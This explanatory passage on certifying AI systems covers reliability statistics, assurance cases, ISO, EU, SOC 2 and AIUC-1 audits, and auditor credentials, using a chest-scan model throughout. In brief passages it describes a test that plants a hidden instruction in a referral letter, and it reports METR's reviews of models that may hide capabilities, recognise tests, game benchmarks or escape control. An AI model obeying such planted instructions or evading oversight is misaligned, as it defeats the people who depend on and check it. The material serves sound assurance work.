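Assessors sometimes avoid the problem by treating all failure rates as equally likely. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much this assumption can reduce the testing required. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks. If all rates are equally likely, 4,602 tasks without a failure are enough. If the assessor divides the rates into three ranges, keeps each range's probability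 the same and assumes the worst within each range, the number rises to 46,861. Most of the confidence in the first calculation therefore came from details of the starting belief that the assessor may have had no reason to hold.

Evidence from an older version needs the same caution, because even small software changes can shift behaviour significantly (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025).

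### An assurance case for the chest scans

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a given use, with evidence for each step. NCC Group (2024), a British security company, says the aim is to show that a system is "adequately dependable" in a particular setting. Conventional standards mostly list the evidence a company must produce, so the American research institute SRI considers the explicit argument the main novelty of assurance cases.

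The approach grew out of British workplace safety. A committee in the 1970s found that detailed rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect, according to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). Britain began to require companies to assess their own risks and justify their controls. Such justifications, called safety cases, now exist for oil platforms, railways and some American medical devices.

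The case starts from a specific top claim, because no system is dependable in every respect, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out. For the double failure, it could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** for at most one urgent scan in 100,000, the model misses it and no radiologist opens it within four hours | The three claims below | Some patients come to harm in less than four hours |
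| The model misses at most 0.65% of urgent scans | The test on 3,000 urgent scans; the silent trial on 150 | This hospital's patients are harder; the reference labels are wrong |
| The timer fails for at most one overdue scan in 1,000 | 2,995 simulated overdue scans without a failure | The simulation skipped the hospital's real network |
| The two failures are unrelated | The timer uses only the scan's age and runs on its own server | Both failures are more common at night |

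If all three supporting claims hold, double failures affect at most 0.65% × 0.1% of urgent scans, or 0.65 in 100,000. That rate meets the target, and establishing it requires thousands of test cases instead of 300,000.

The saving comes almost entirely from the claim that the failures are unrelated. Suppose a tenth of the scans arrive at night and the timer fails only then, perhaps because a nightly backup slows the server. The timer still fails on one scan in 1,000 overall, but on one in 100 at night. If half of the model's misses also happen at night, double failures affect 0.65% × 0.5 × 1% of urgent scans, or about 3.3 in 100,000, more than three times the target. With no assumption about how the failures are related, the lowest limit the evidence supports is 100 in 100,000, because every timer failure might coincide with a miss.

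Using a second AI model as the backup would probably make this worse. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose two models each miss half of the hardest 1% of scans and catch all the others, so each misses 0.5% overall. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same scan 2.5 times in 100,000. But because all the misses fall among the same hard scans, both would miss 250 in 100,000, even if the two models' results on each hard scan were independent.

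A defeater is a doubt that would overturn a claim or its support. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which suggest that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which break the link between the evidence and the claim. If the hospital finds 40 missed scans in a year when the certificate allows for an average of 24, that rebuts the claim about the model. If the simulated scans never passed through the real network, the claim about the timer may still be true, but the tests no longer support it. The hospital may have to stop using the model in the first case, while better tests could resolve the second.

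The top claim has a more basic weakness. Some collapsed lungs can kill well within four hours, so the hospital could meet its target and still lose patients. It might cut the wait to one hour for emergency department scans, but then the case would also have to show that the radiologists can keep up.

The company has little reason to look for such problems in its own case. Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, therefore calls for an active search for defeaters, including counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. The 2020 paper *Assurance 2.0* reports that existing assurance cases worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but worked poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. For the chest scans, an intensive-care doctor might write a better counter-case than another software engineer.

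### Integrity levels

The certifier also has to decide how much evidence each part of the system needs. Many industries use integrity levels, which set a target according to how much harm a failure could do. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, runs from Level E up to Level A, for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Rushby (2017) counts what each of the top four levels demands:

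| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Levels A and B require nearly the same tasks, but Level B requires a third fewer independent checks. The aviation industry apparently considers independent checking one of the best uses of extra effort.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, sets failure rates for safety integrity levels 1 to 4. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as the timer, level 2 covers rates between one failure in 1,000 and one in 100, and level 3 covers rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The timer's target of one in 1,000 is on the border between the two levels.

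An integrity level sets a target failure rate, but completing the tasks listed for that level doesn't establish that the equipment meets the target. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still don't agree on what reliability they can claim after following the practices for a level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Some engineers conclude that good practice is all anyone can ask for, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that it is better to admit limited confidence, and then either openly accept a weaker target or leave the system out of service.

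Levels still help in deciding where to spend effort. The hospital can set its strictest requirements for the timer, which engineers can understand completely, and somewhat weaker ones for the neural network. But the timer doesn't protect patients who can't wait four hours, so for them the network must meet the strictest requirements.

### What a proof can certify

Engineers could go beyond testing the timer and prove that every scan older than four hours moves to the top of the queue, provided the clock is right and the server is running.

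A mathematical proof can show that small changes to a neural network's input won't change its answer. One method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, suppose a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, raises the alarm when 2x − y is above 0.4. For a scan with x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, the result is 0.8. If noise can shift each input by up to 0.1, x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The result is then at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so noise of this size can't stop the alarm. Testing couldn't cover all these inputs, because there are infinitely many.

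In a large network, the ranges pass through many layers and often become too wide to be useful. The calculation treats two uses of the same input as if they could vary separately, so it gives x − x a range from −0.2 to 0.2 when the true answer is always zero. An attempted proof can therefore fail even when the network is stable. Exact methods avoid this problem but become slow as networks grow. They can take hours on about 300 neurons, and a model that reads scans is far larger.

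An even more serious obstacle is that nobody can define an urgent scan in terms of pixels, so a proof can't show that the model will recognise a clot in the next patient. A proof can still show that slight noise won't change the answer on the 2,988 urgent test scans that the model caught.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini identified two general problems with proofs. The people or programs that write them make mistakes, and the result applies to a formal description rather than to the real product. Software that checks every step has largely solved the first problem but can't solve the second. If a technician sets the clock two hours slow, a correctly proved timer will leave scans unread for six hours. By 2011, they were also complaining that nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. A certificate that cites a proof should therefore name the property,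 the inputs it covers and the assumptions about the equipment.

### Putting a number on the argument

Suppose the certifier is 95% sure of the claim about the model, 95% sure of the claim about the timer, and 80% sure that their failures are unrelated. These figures are personal judgements, not confidence levels from a test. Multiplying them gives 72% for the top claim if the doubts are independent. Subtracting the doubts (5, 5 and 20 points) from 100 gives 70%, which is a safe minimum however the doubts are related.

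Researchers have proposed many calculations that are more elaborate. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to start from.

A single number can hide missing evidence. One of the twelve methods takes a weighted average, so a company that had dealt fully with nineteen equally weighted hazards and ignored the twentieth would score 95%. A sensible assessor would still withhold approval until somebody had looked at the twentieth. The result can also depend on how the writer divides up the hazards. If the scores are multiplied, one hazard at 95% gives a total of 95%, but splitting it into five smaller hazards at 95% each lowers the total to 77%, although the system is the same.

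Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods work. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The method's results typically differed from the students' ratings by 0.7 to 1.1 points, about as much as a student's own ratings differed when rating the same argument twice. But the researchers had used the same ratings to set up the method, and the students may have been wrong. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared the confidence figures with how often systems later failed.

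Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that avoiding numbers has dangers too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that numbers can also mislead, as when NASA's managers relied on risk estimates before the Challenger disaster despite their engineers' concerns. In Assurance 2.0, assessors therefore calculate only after checking the logic and searching for defeaters, so an ignored hazard should stop the case before they compute an average.

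Bloomfield and Rushby have also stopped recommending their earlier formulas for general use, which multiply the confidence in each claim or add up the doubts. In a large case, both formulas give low confidence almost regardless of the argument. Ten claims at 95% each come to 60% by multiplying confidences and 50% by adding doubts. Their new method depends on why a claim has several supports. Suppose two radiologists recheck the test labels and each finds 80% of the errors. If they work independently and overlook different things, 4% of the errors remain. At worst, they miss the same errors and 20% remain. The second check can only help, but multiplication would count it as another source of doubt.

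They report that the new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This answers the logical objection, but the lack of evidence from real systems is harder to address. A calculation can avoid every known paradox and still assign 90% confidence to cases that fail a third of the time, and only records of many cases and their outcomes could reveal that.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks. It presents the confidence figures as a way to compare options before deployment, even if nobody can give a trustworthy absolute probability. Few practitioners seem to work this way yet. In a study of 19 practitioners that the paper cites, at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, and neither of two rival numerical approaches was named more often.

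Comparison also seems the best use for the hospital. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts can rarely be certain of a reliability claim, and that the remaining doubt can matter more than the claim. Suppose the certifier is 70% sure that double failures affect at most one urgent scan in 100,000, and thinks that otherwise the rate could be 100 in 100,000. The average to plan for is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100, or about 31 in 100,000. That is roughly one patient a year instead of one in 27 years, and nearly all of it comes from the 30% doubt. The hospital would gain almost nothing from claiming a rate below 1 in 100,000, but could gain a lot from testing the timer at night.

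The certificate should therefore list the open doubts instead of printing "70%". NCC Group (2024) also suggests that the evaluator finish with a plain statement of whether, on the basis of the case, they judge the system to be adequately safe. For the chest scans, the new entries could read:

- **Claim (double failures):** for at most one urgent scan in 100,000, the model misses it and no radiologist opens it within four hours. This assumes that the timer works as well at night as by day.
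- **Evidence:** the assurance case, the timer tests, and a counter-case by an intensive-care doctor.
- **Open doubts:** nobody has tested the timer during the nightly backup, and four hours may be too long for some collapsed lungs.
- **Judgement:** adequately safe for patients who can wait four hours, once the timer has passed its night tests. Not yet shown to be safe for emergency patients.

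## Certifying the company's controls and grading the depth of an audit

So far, all the evidence on the chest-scan certificate concerns one frozen version of the model. If the company releases a new version every month, a certifier that repeats the full test each time will need 36,000 fresh urgent scans a year, which is about ten years' supply at this hospital.

Many auditors therefore prefer to examine the company, including how it tests each release, who can change an alarm threshold and what happens when a hospital reports a missed scan. Such controls change more slowly than the models. Brundage and colleagues argue for this approach with developers of the most capable general-purpose models, where a change to the model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to review governance and other slow-changing matters in depth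 periodically, monitor fast-changing ones automatically, and return after a major release or a serious incident. They also point out that a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it, which a certificate for a released product would not cover.

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reached a similar view after trying both approaches. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release. The report deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

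Accountants would like to do some of these audits. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that they have the credibility and skills to evaluate AI systems, but concedes that developers rarely let outsiders check their software.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. The company decides which apply and must justify leaving any out. The certifier first reviews the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

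At the chest-scan company, the auditor might ask for the records of the March release. The company's procedure requires a test on every scanner type and the signature of the head of quality. If the auditor finds both, the company has followed its procedure. But the company also chose the pass mark, and the standard sets no limit on misses. If the pass mark allows a miss rate of 10%, the company can sell a version that misses 9% of urgent scans and keep its certificate. An auditor could object that 10% doesn't fit the company's own risk assessment, but would need to know something about radiology to do so.

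The certificate also has a stated scope, which a buyer should check before relying on the certificate. A company with offices in two cities might have certified only the office that doesn't build the chest-scan model.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, notably on what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they should allow for an audit. Auditors need this knowledge because someone who has never worked with machine learning can confirm that a test report exists but may not ask whether the developers tuned the model on the test scans.

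Accreditation boards started accrediting certifiers before these rules were ready. ANAB, an American board, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited the audit firm Sensiba the following May. The accounting firm Aprio joined the market in July 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). A buyer who receives an early certificate could reasonably ask whether the certifier has since shown that it meets ISO/IEC 42006.

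### When European law requires an outside assessor

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but in many cases the provider may carry it out alone.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric uses, such as recognising emotions from faces | The provider, if it fully applies official European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
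| AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. EU lawmakers postponed both in 2026, partly because the standards weren't ready.

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. A European bank could do this for its credit model without an outside assessor. The developers of the emotion-recognition system for the art installation will need a notified body if the standards are still missing when the rules take effect.

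A notified body can examine much more than an ISO auditor can. It reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it may inspect the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it can demand more or run its own. It can examine the trained model's parameters when other ways of checking have failed. Its certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

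The chest-scan model already falls under the EU's medical device law and would very likely need certification by a notified body. If the model belongs to one of the middle risk classes, that body audits the company's quality management but reads the technical files of only a sample of its devices. The company could therefore hold a valid certificate even though nobody at the notified body has yet read the model's file. From August 2028, the AI Act is due to strengthen the body's right to inspect data and run tests. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices largely out of these AI rules, so hospitals can't count on this change.

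### SOC 2 joined to AIUC-1

American software buyers more often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. The criteria come from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of its data processing. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

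A type 2 report is more informative than an ISO certificate because it lists the accountant's tests and the exceptions they found. The hospital might read, for example, that the company requires two people to approve every change to an alarm threshold, but that 2 of the 25 changes inspected had only one approval. The hospital would not learn from the report how many urgent scans the model misses. AICPA opened a consultation on revised criteria in October 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

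AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, adds tests of behaviour. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also offers insurance. The audit firm Schellman lists the standard's six principles as security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors and holds the certificate, describes testing with thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. Auditors also inspect the agent's code, settings and logs, and AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba.

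In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

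The two parts complement each other. Suppose the company replaces its sorting model with an agent that reads referral letters, reorders the queue and sends messages to radiologists. The SOC 2 examiner could check who is allowed to change the agent's permissions. The AIUC-1 tester could hide an instruction in a referral letter to treat the scan as routine, then see whether the agent follows it.

The accounting firm KPMG had one of its agents certified after more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities, CFO Dive reports. This result is hard to turn into an error rate because testers choose attacks they expect to be difficult. If the tests had been a random sample of the agent's daily work, they would support an upper limit of about 0.33% on serious failures, at 95% confidence. The real failure rate could be much lower in ordinary use, or higher if a determined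 attacker finds a method the testers didn't try.

Quarterly retesting improves on a three-year certificate, but a fault the company introduces the day after a test can still go unnoticed for three months. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser is cautious about the standard, whose value will depend on how well its structure, governance and market acceptance hold up. According to CFO Dive, KPMG doesn't recommend certification for every agent and advises companies to match the depth of testing to an agent's purpose, authority and access.

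### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long had names for different levels of assurance, based on how much evidence they gather. For "reasonable" assurance, they gather enough to state an opinion, such as "in our opinion, the company tested every release as its procedure requires". For "limited" assurance, they do less, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise. A SOC 2 examination gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute.

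The difference in effort can matter a great deal. Suppose the company put out 40 software releases last year and skipped the required test for four of them. An auditor who picks release records at random may miss all four:

| Records inspected | Chance of finding none of the four |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 5% |

An auditor who inspects five records can honestly report that nothing came to their attention, and would find no violations more than half the time even if the company had broken its own rule four times. A buyer should ask how many records the auditor inspected and who picked them, because a company that selects the sample can leave out the four records that show violations.

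Inspecting all 40 records would still not help if somebody at the company had forged the missing reports.

### Four levels for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to account for possible deception. At low levels, an auditor has limited time and trusts much of what the company provides. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and makes fewer assumptions, and verification eventually becomes continuous. Depending on the level, the auditor could have access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff.

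| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | For a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | Conclusions mainly about one system | Risks elsewhere in the company; misleading information |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | With more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about the company's risks as well | A careful deception that matches the records |
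| AAL-3 (high) | With few assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Stronger conclusions about the whole company | Some possibility of serious deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuously, with methods that withstand deception | Ruling out deception large enough to matter | Dangers that nobody knows how to test for |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for developers of frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. So no developer of frontier AI can currently get an audit that would rule out serious deception by that developer.

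The chest-scan company is much easier to audit. The hospital's silent trial uses its own patients and radiologists' findings, so a forged test report could not explain why the model missed none of the 150 urgent scans. Nobody can run an equivalent trial for a model's willingness to deceive its developers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The report's discussion of misalignment is organised much like an assurance case, with eight main claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

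Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

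These two conclusions are compatible, but a pass or fail mark would have hidden one of them. Similarly, a hospital's assessor could write that a model probably misses few urgent scans because the hospital's cases are easy, but that the test was too weak to reveal a bad model. The hospital could keep using the model for now and would know to stop relying on the assessor's judgement once harder cases arrive. For Anthropic, the equivalent change is a more capable model, which may be only months away.

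Jurkovic and colleagues also stated that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. The review probably falls short of AAL-1 as Brundage and colleagues define it. Even so, the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing.

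METR had much better access for its next review, of a different section of the same report. That section covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development by automating AI research. In reviewing a February report, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

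Better access made the findings harder for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

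Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks that outside evaluators have a valuable role but that it is premature to talk of "auditing" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game them. If Cotra is right, a deeper audit of a frontier developer can establish whether the company is honest about its evidence, but not whether that evidence is good enough. The objection is much weaker for the chest scans, because radiologists can usually agree on whether the model missed a collapsed lung.

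### Good controls and bad models

A company can follow excellent procedures and still sell a poor model. Suppose the chest-scan company tests every new version on 300 recent urgent scans and blocks any version that misses more than five. The auditor confirms that staff never skip this step. A version with a true miss rate of 3% would pass about 11% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 1%, well above the certified 0.65%, would pass 92% of the time. The hospital could therefore receive a worse model than the one it approved, even though the auditor's report was accurate.

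A research prototype tries to deal with this by assessing procedures and results together. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, give the assurer four tools:

- a matrix that shows who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life;
- interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people the system affects;
- a rubric for scoring both how the team worked and what the system achieves;
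- a template for the final report, with recommendations.

The researchers tried the tools on a large company's program for tagging business documents and a public agency's program for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework is comprehensive, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They also learned that assurers need flexibility and that the timing of the assessment matters.

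This is encouraging for a prototype, but the researchers who designed the framework also ran both trials. Two cases can't show whether other assurers would reach the same verdicts, or whether systems with high scores fail less often. Kim and colleagues say they did not try to establish that good processes cause good results. They make the common assumption that the way people build a system affects how it behaves, and treat process and results as two incomplete signals.

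A stronger reason to audit the chest-scan company's controls is that the 0.65% limit depends on how the company developed and selected the model, which test results can't reveal. If the developers had tested twenty versions and submitted only the luckiest, or had tuned the model on the test scans, the calculation would look the same. An auditor who reads the access logs and the list of abandoned versions has a good chance of finding out. The audit makes the test result more believable, though it can't show that the model is good.

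The company's monthly releases need an entry of their own. If a new version misses five of the 300 scans, that test alone supports a limit of only 3.5%. If it misses none, the limit is 1%. Neither is as strict as the original 0.65%, so the certifier shouldn't let the old figure carry over. The new lines could read:

- **Evidence (company controls):** an independent accounting firm examined the controls over testing, releases and alarm thresholds for the first half of the year. It gave reasonable assurance that they worked, apart from two threshold changes with only one approval. It read every access log for the certifier's test set and found no use of the scans before the test.
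- **Confidence (company controls):** reasonable assurance, which is an assurance level and has no bearing on the 95%.
- **Later versions:** not covered by the 0.65% limit. The company must send each hospital the number of misses in the 300-scan release test and the limit that it supports, and the hospital decides whether to install the new version.

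## Making model assurance a regulated profession

Whoever signs the chest-scan certificate vouches for several judgements that no formula can settle, such as whether the reference labels are good enough and whether the timer tends to fail on the same nights as the model. Some of these judgements change the numbers on the certificate. If the company had supplied three near-identical scans from each patient, a certifier who trusted its description of the data would certify 0.65%, while one who checked the patient numbers would certify 0.91%.

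The hospital can't redo this work, so it has about as much reason to trust the certificate as it has to trust the person who signed it. A certifier who isn't skilled enough might not think to check the patient numbers, and one who hopes to sell the company other services might check them but not report a problem.

A certifier also needs something to lose. Suppose that signing the 0.65% figure would bring $50,000 of further work from the company, with a 5% chance that anyone would discover the mistake. The certifier would then expect to gain financially by staying silent, unless discovery would cost them more than $1 million. Few individuals could pay a fine of that size, but someone who loses the right to practise in mid-career can lose as much in future income. Most people are more honest than this calculation assumes, but it is still a fair argument for a profession that can expel its members.

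### The work and the people who do it now

For the chest-scan model, the work divides roughly like this:

| Task | Skill it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Fix the claim and the context of use before seeing any results | Radiology, and some law |
| Draw the test cases and calculate the limits | Statistics |
| Recheck the reference labels and look for shortcuts, such as a model that recognises chest tubes | Radiology |
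| Compare the access logs and the abandoned versions with the company's account | Audit practice |
| Argue against the conclusion, then sign or refuse | Enough of each skill to question the specialists |

Hardly anyone has all the skills that assurance needs. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, and that a team of specialists does it better than a generalist. But the specialists have to understand each other. A lawyer may know what "sufficiently representative" means in a statute without knowing how many portable scans it requires. Small firms may also struggle to employ so many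 kinds of expert.

Several existing occupations do part of the job. Bank validators are probably the closest match, because they test models they did not build and can recommend against using them. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues had worked with data scientists from finance and found their experience of model risk management useful for other kinds of AI. But most validators have worked only with financial data, and only for the bank that owns the model. Actuaries, who estimate what insurers will pay in future claims, know statistics and are used to signing formal opinions. Evaluators such as METR know how to find out what an advanced model can do, but few are trained to check whether a company's records are genuine. Accounting firms have that training, as well as insurance and long-established independence rules, but their staff would rarely notice an error in medical data,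 such as a mislabelled clot.

Skills also go out of date. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so a certifier who qualified on chatbots could have to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents.

### The appointed actuary

Insurance is a working example of personal sign-off on a model. An insurer collects premiums now and pays some of the claims years later, so it has to estimate those claims and set aside money, known as reserves, to pay them. If the estimate is too low, the insurer can look profitable while heading for bankruptcy. American regulators therefore require the board of a property insurer to appoint a qualified actuary, who signs an opinion on the reserves every year.

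The actuary has to find the reserves reasonable, too low or too high, or else give a qualified opinion or no opinion. The actuary also states how large an error would matter and whether there is a significant risk of one. For example, an insurer might hold $400 million in reserves where the actuary considers anything between $390 million and $440 million reasonable. If an error of $30 million would matter, the actuary could find the reserves reasonable and still warn that claims might exceed them by more than that.

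To qualify to sign, American actuaries must pass exams, have at least three years of relevant experience and complete 30 hours of continuing education a year. A disciplinary board investigates complaints and can recommend expulsion from the professional bodies, which would normally end an actuary's career as a signatory.

The rules on dismissal are the most worth copying. A board may replace its appointed actuary, but it must notify the state regulator within five business days. It must then report any disagreements it had with the actuary about the opinion in the previous two years, and the former actuary can confirm or dispute this account. Under the same rules, the chest-scan company could still replace a certifier who calculated 0.91% with one who signed 0.65%, but the hospital would find out.

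An actuary's judgement can also be checked, because later claims show whether the reserves were adequate. Certifiers could build a similar record. If someone has signed 50 limits at 95% confidence, no more than two or three should turn out to be wrong on average. Six or more errors would occur by chance less than 4% of the time. Buyers would learn more from a public count of these errors than from most diplomas, but hospitals would have to report their missed scans first.

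Personal sign-off has failed too. Britain also had appointed actuaries, and from 1991 to 1997 the one at Equitable Life, an old and respected insurer, was also its chief executive. The company had guaranteed some customers pension rates that it could not afford, and it closed to new business in December 2000. An official inquiry criticised combining the two roles, and Britain abolished the old form of the position a few years later. American rules still let an insurer appoint one of its own employees, who must disclose the relationship. The actuary's signature therefore doesn't meet ISO's definition of certification, which requires an independent third party. A certifier for AI models should probably have both the actuary's personal duty and an outsider's independence.

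A disciplinary board can recognise bad actuarial work because actuaries have decades of claims data and settled methods for using them, an advantage that no rule can give to AI assessors.

### What existing credentials test

Several organisations already train and certify people who assess AI. Groves and colleagues name the audit firm BABL AI, the non-profit ForHumanity and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, also offers a credential, and training companies certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. All of them charge for courses, exams or membership, so they have a financial interest in how much buyers value credentials.

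| Credential | Open to | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP: AI Governance Professional | Anyone | Laws, standards and how organisations govern AI; multiple choice |
| ISACA: Advanced in AI Audit | People who already hold certain audit or accounting qualifications | AI governance, operations and audit techniques; multiple choice |
| BABL AI: AI and algorithm auditor | Anyone who takes the courses | Risk assessment, audit practice, and the statistics of bias and accuracy tests |
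| ForHumanity: certified auditor | Anyone who takes the training | Auditing against one of ForHumanity's own sets of criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Training open to all; full certification usually needs audit experience | Planning and running an audit of a management system |

These credentials could help a hospital choose someone to review the company's procedures, but they are weaker evidence that the holder can certify a miss rate. BABL AI's courses are the most relevant to that task because they include statistics, whereas a person could pass the IAPP exam without calculating a confidence limit.

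A practical exam could fill this gap. Examiners could give each candidate a file of 3,000 test results with planted faults: three scans from each patient, ten urgent scans not labelled as urgent, and a few patients who also appear in the training data. The candidate would have a day to state what limit the data support, if any, and which records they would ask to see. A candidate who only entered 12 misses and 3,000 scans into the formula would fail. Examiners would need new files every year, and marking would cost far more than it does for a multiple-choice test.

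Groves and colleagues recommend dividing certification into modules, so that practitioners can demonstrate core knowledge and then add specialisms. A certifier might qualify for medical images but not for credit models. This seems better than one general title, because a good credit validator may not realise that a model has learned to recognise chest tubes.

### Illinois requires audits, California registers auditors

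A state can regulate an occupation by keeping a register of the people who practise it, by reserving a title for those who pass a test or, most strictly, by licensing practitioners and forbidding everyone else to do the work. None of the American laws passed in 2026 goes as far as licensing.

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. The audit duty covers "large frontier developers", according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law does not apply to the chest-scan company, whose revenue and model are both far too small. California and New York have similar safety laws but no such audit duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois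 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

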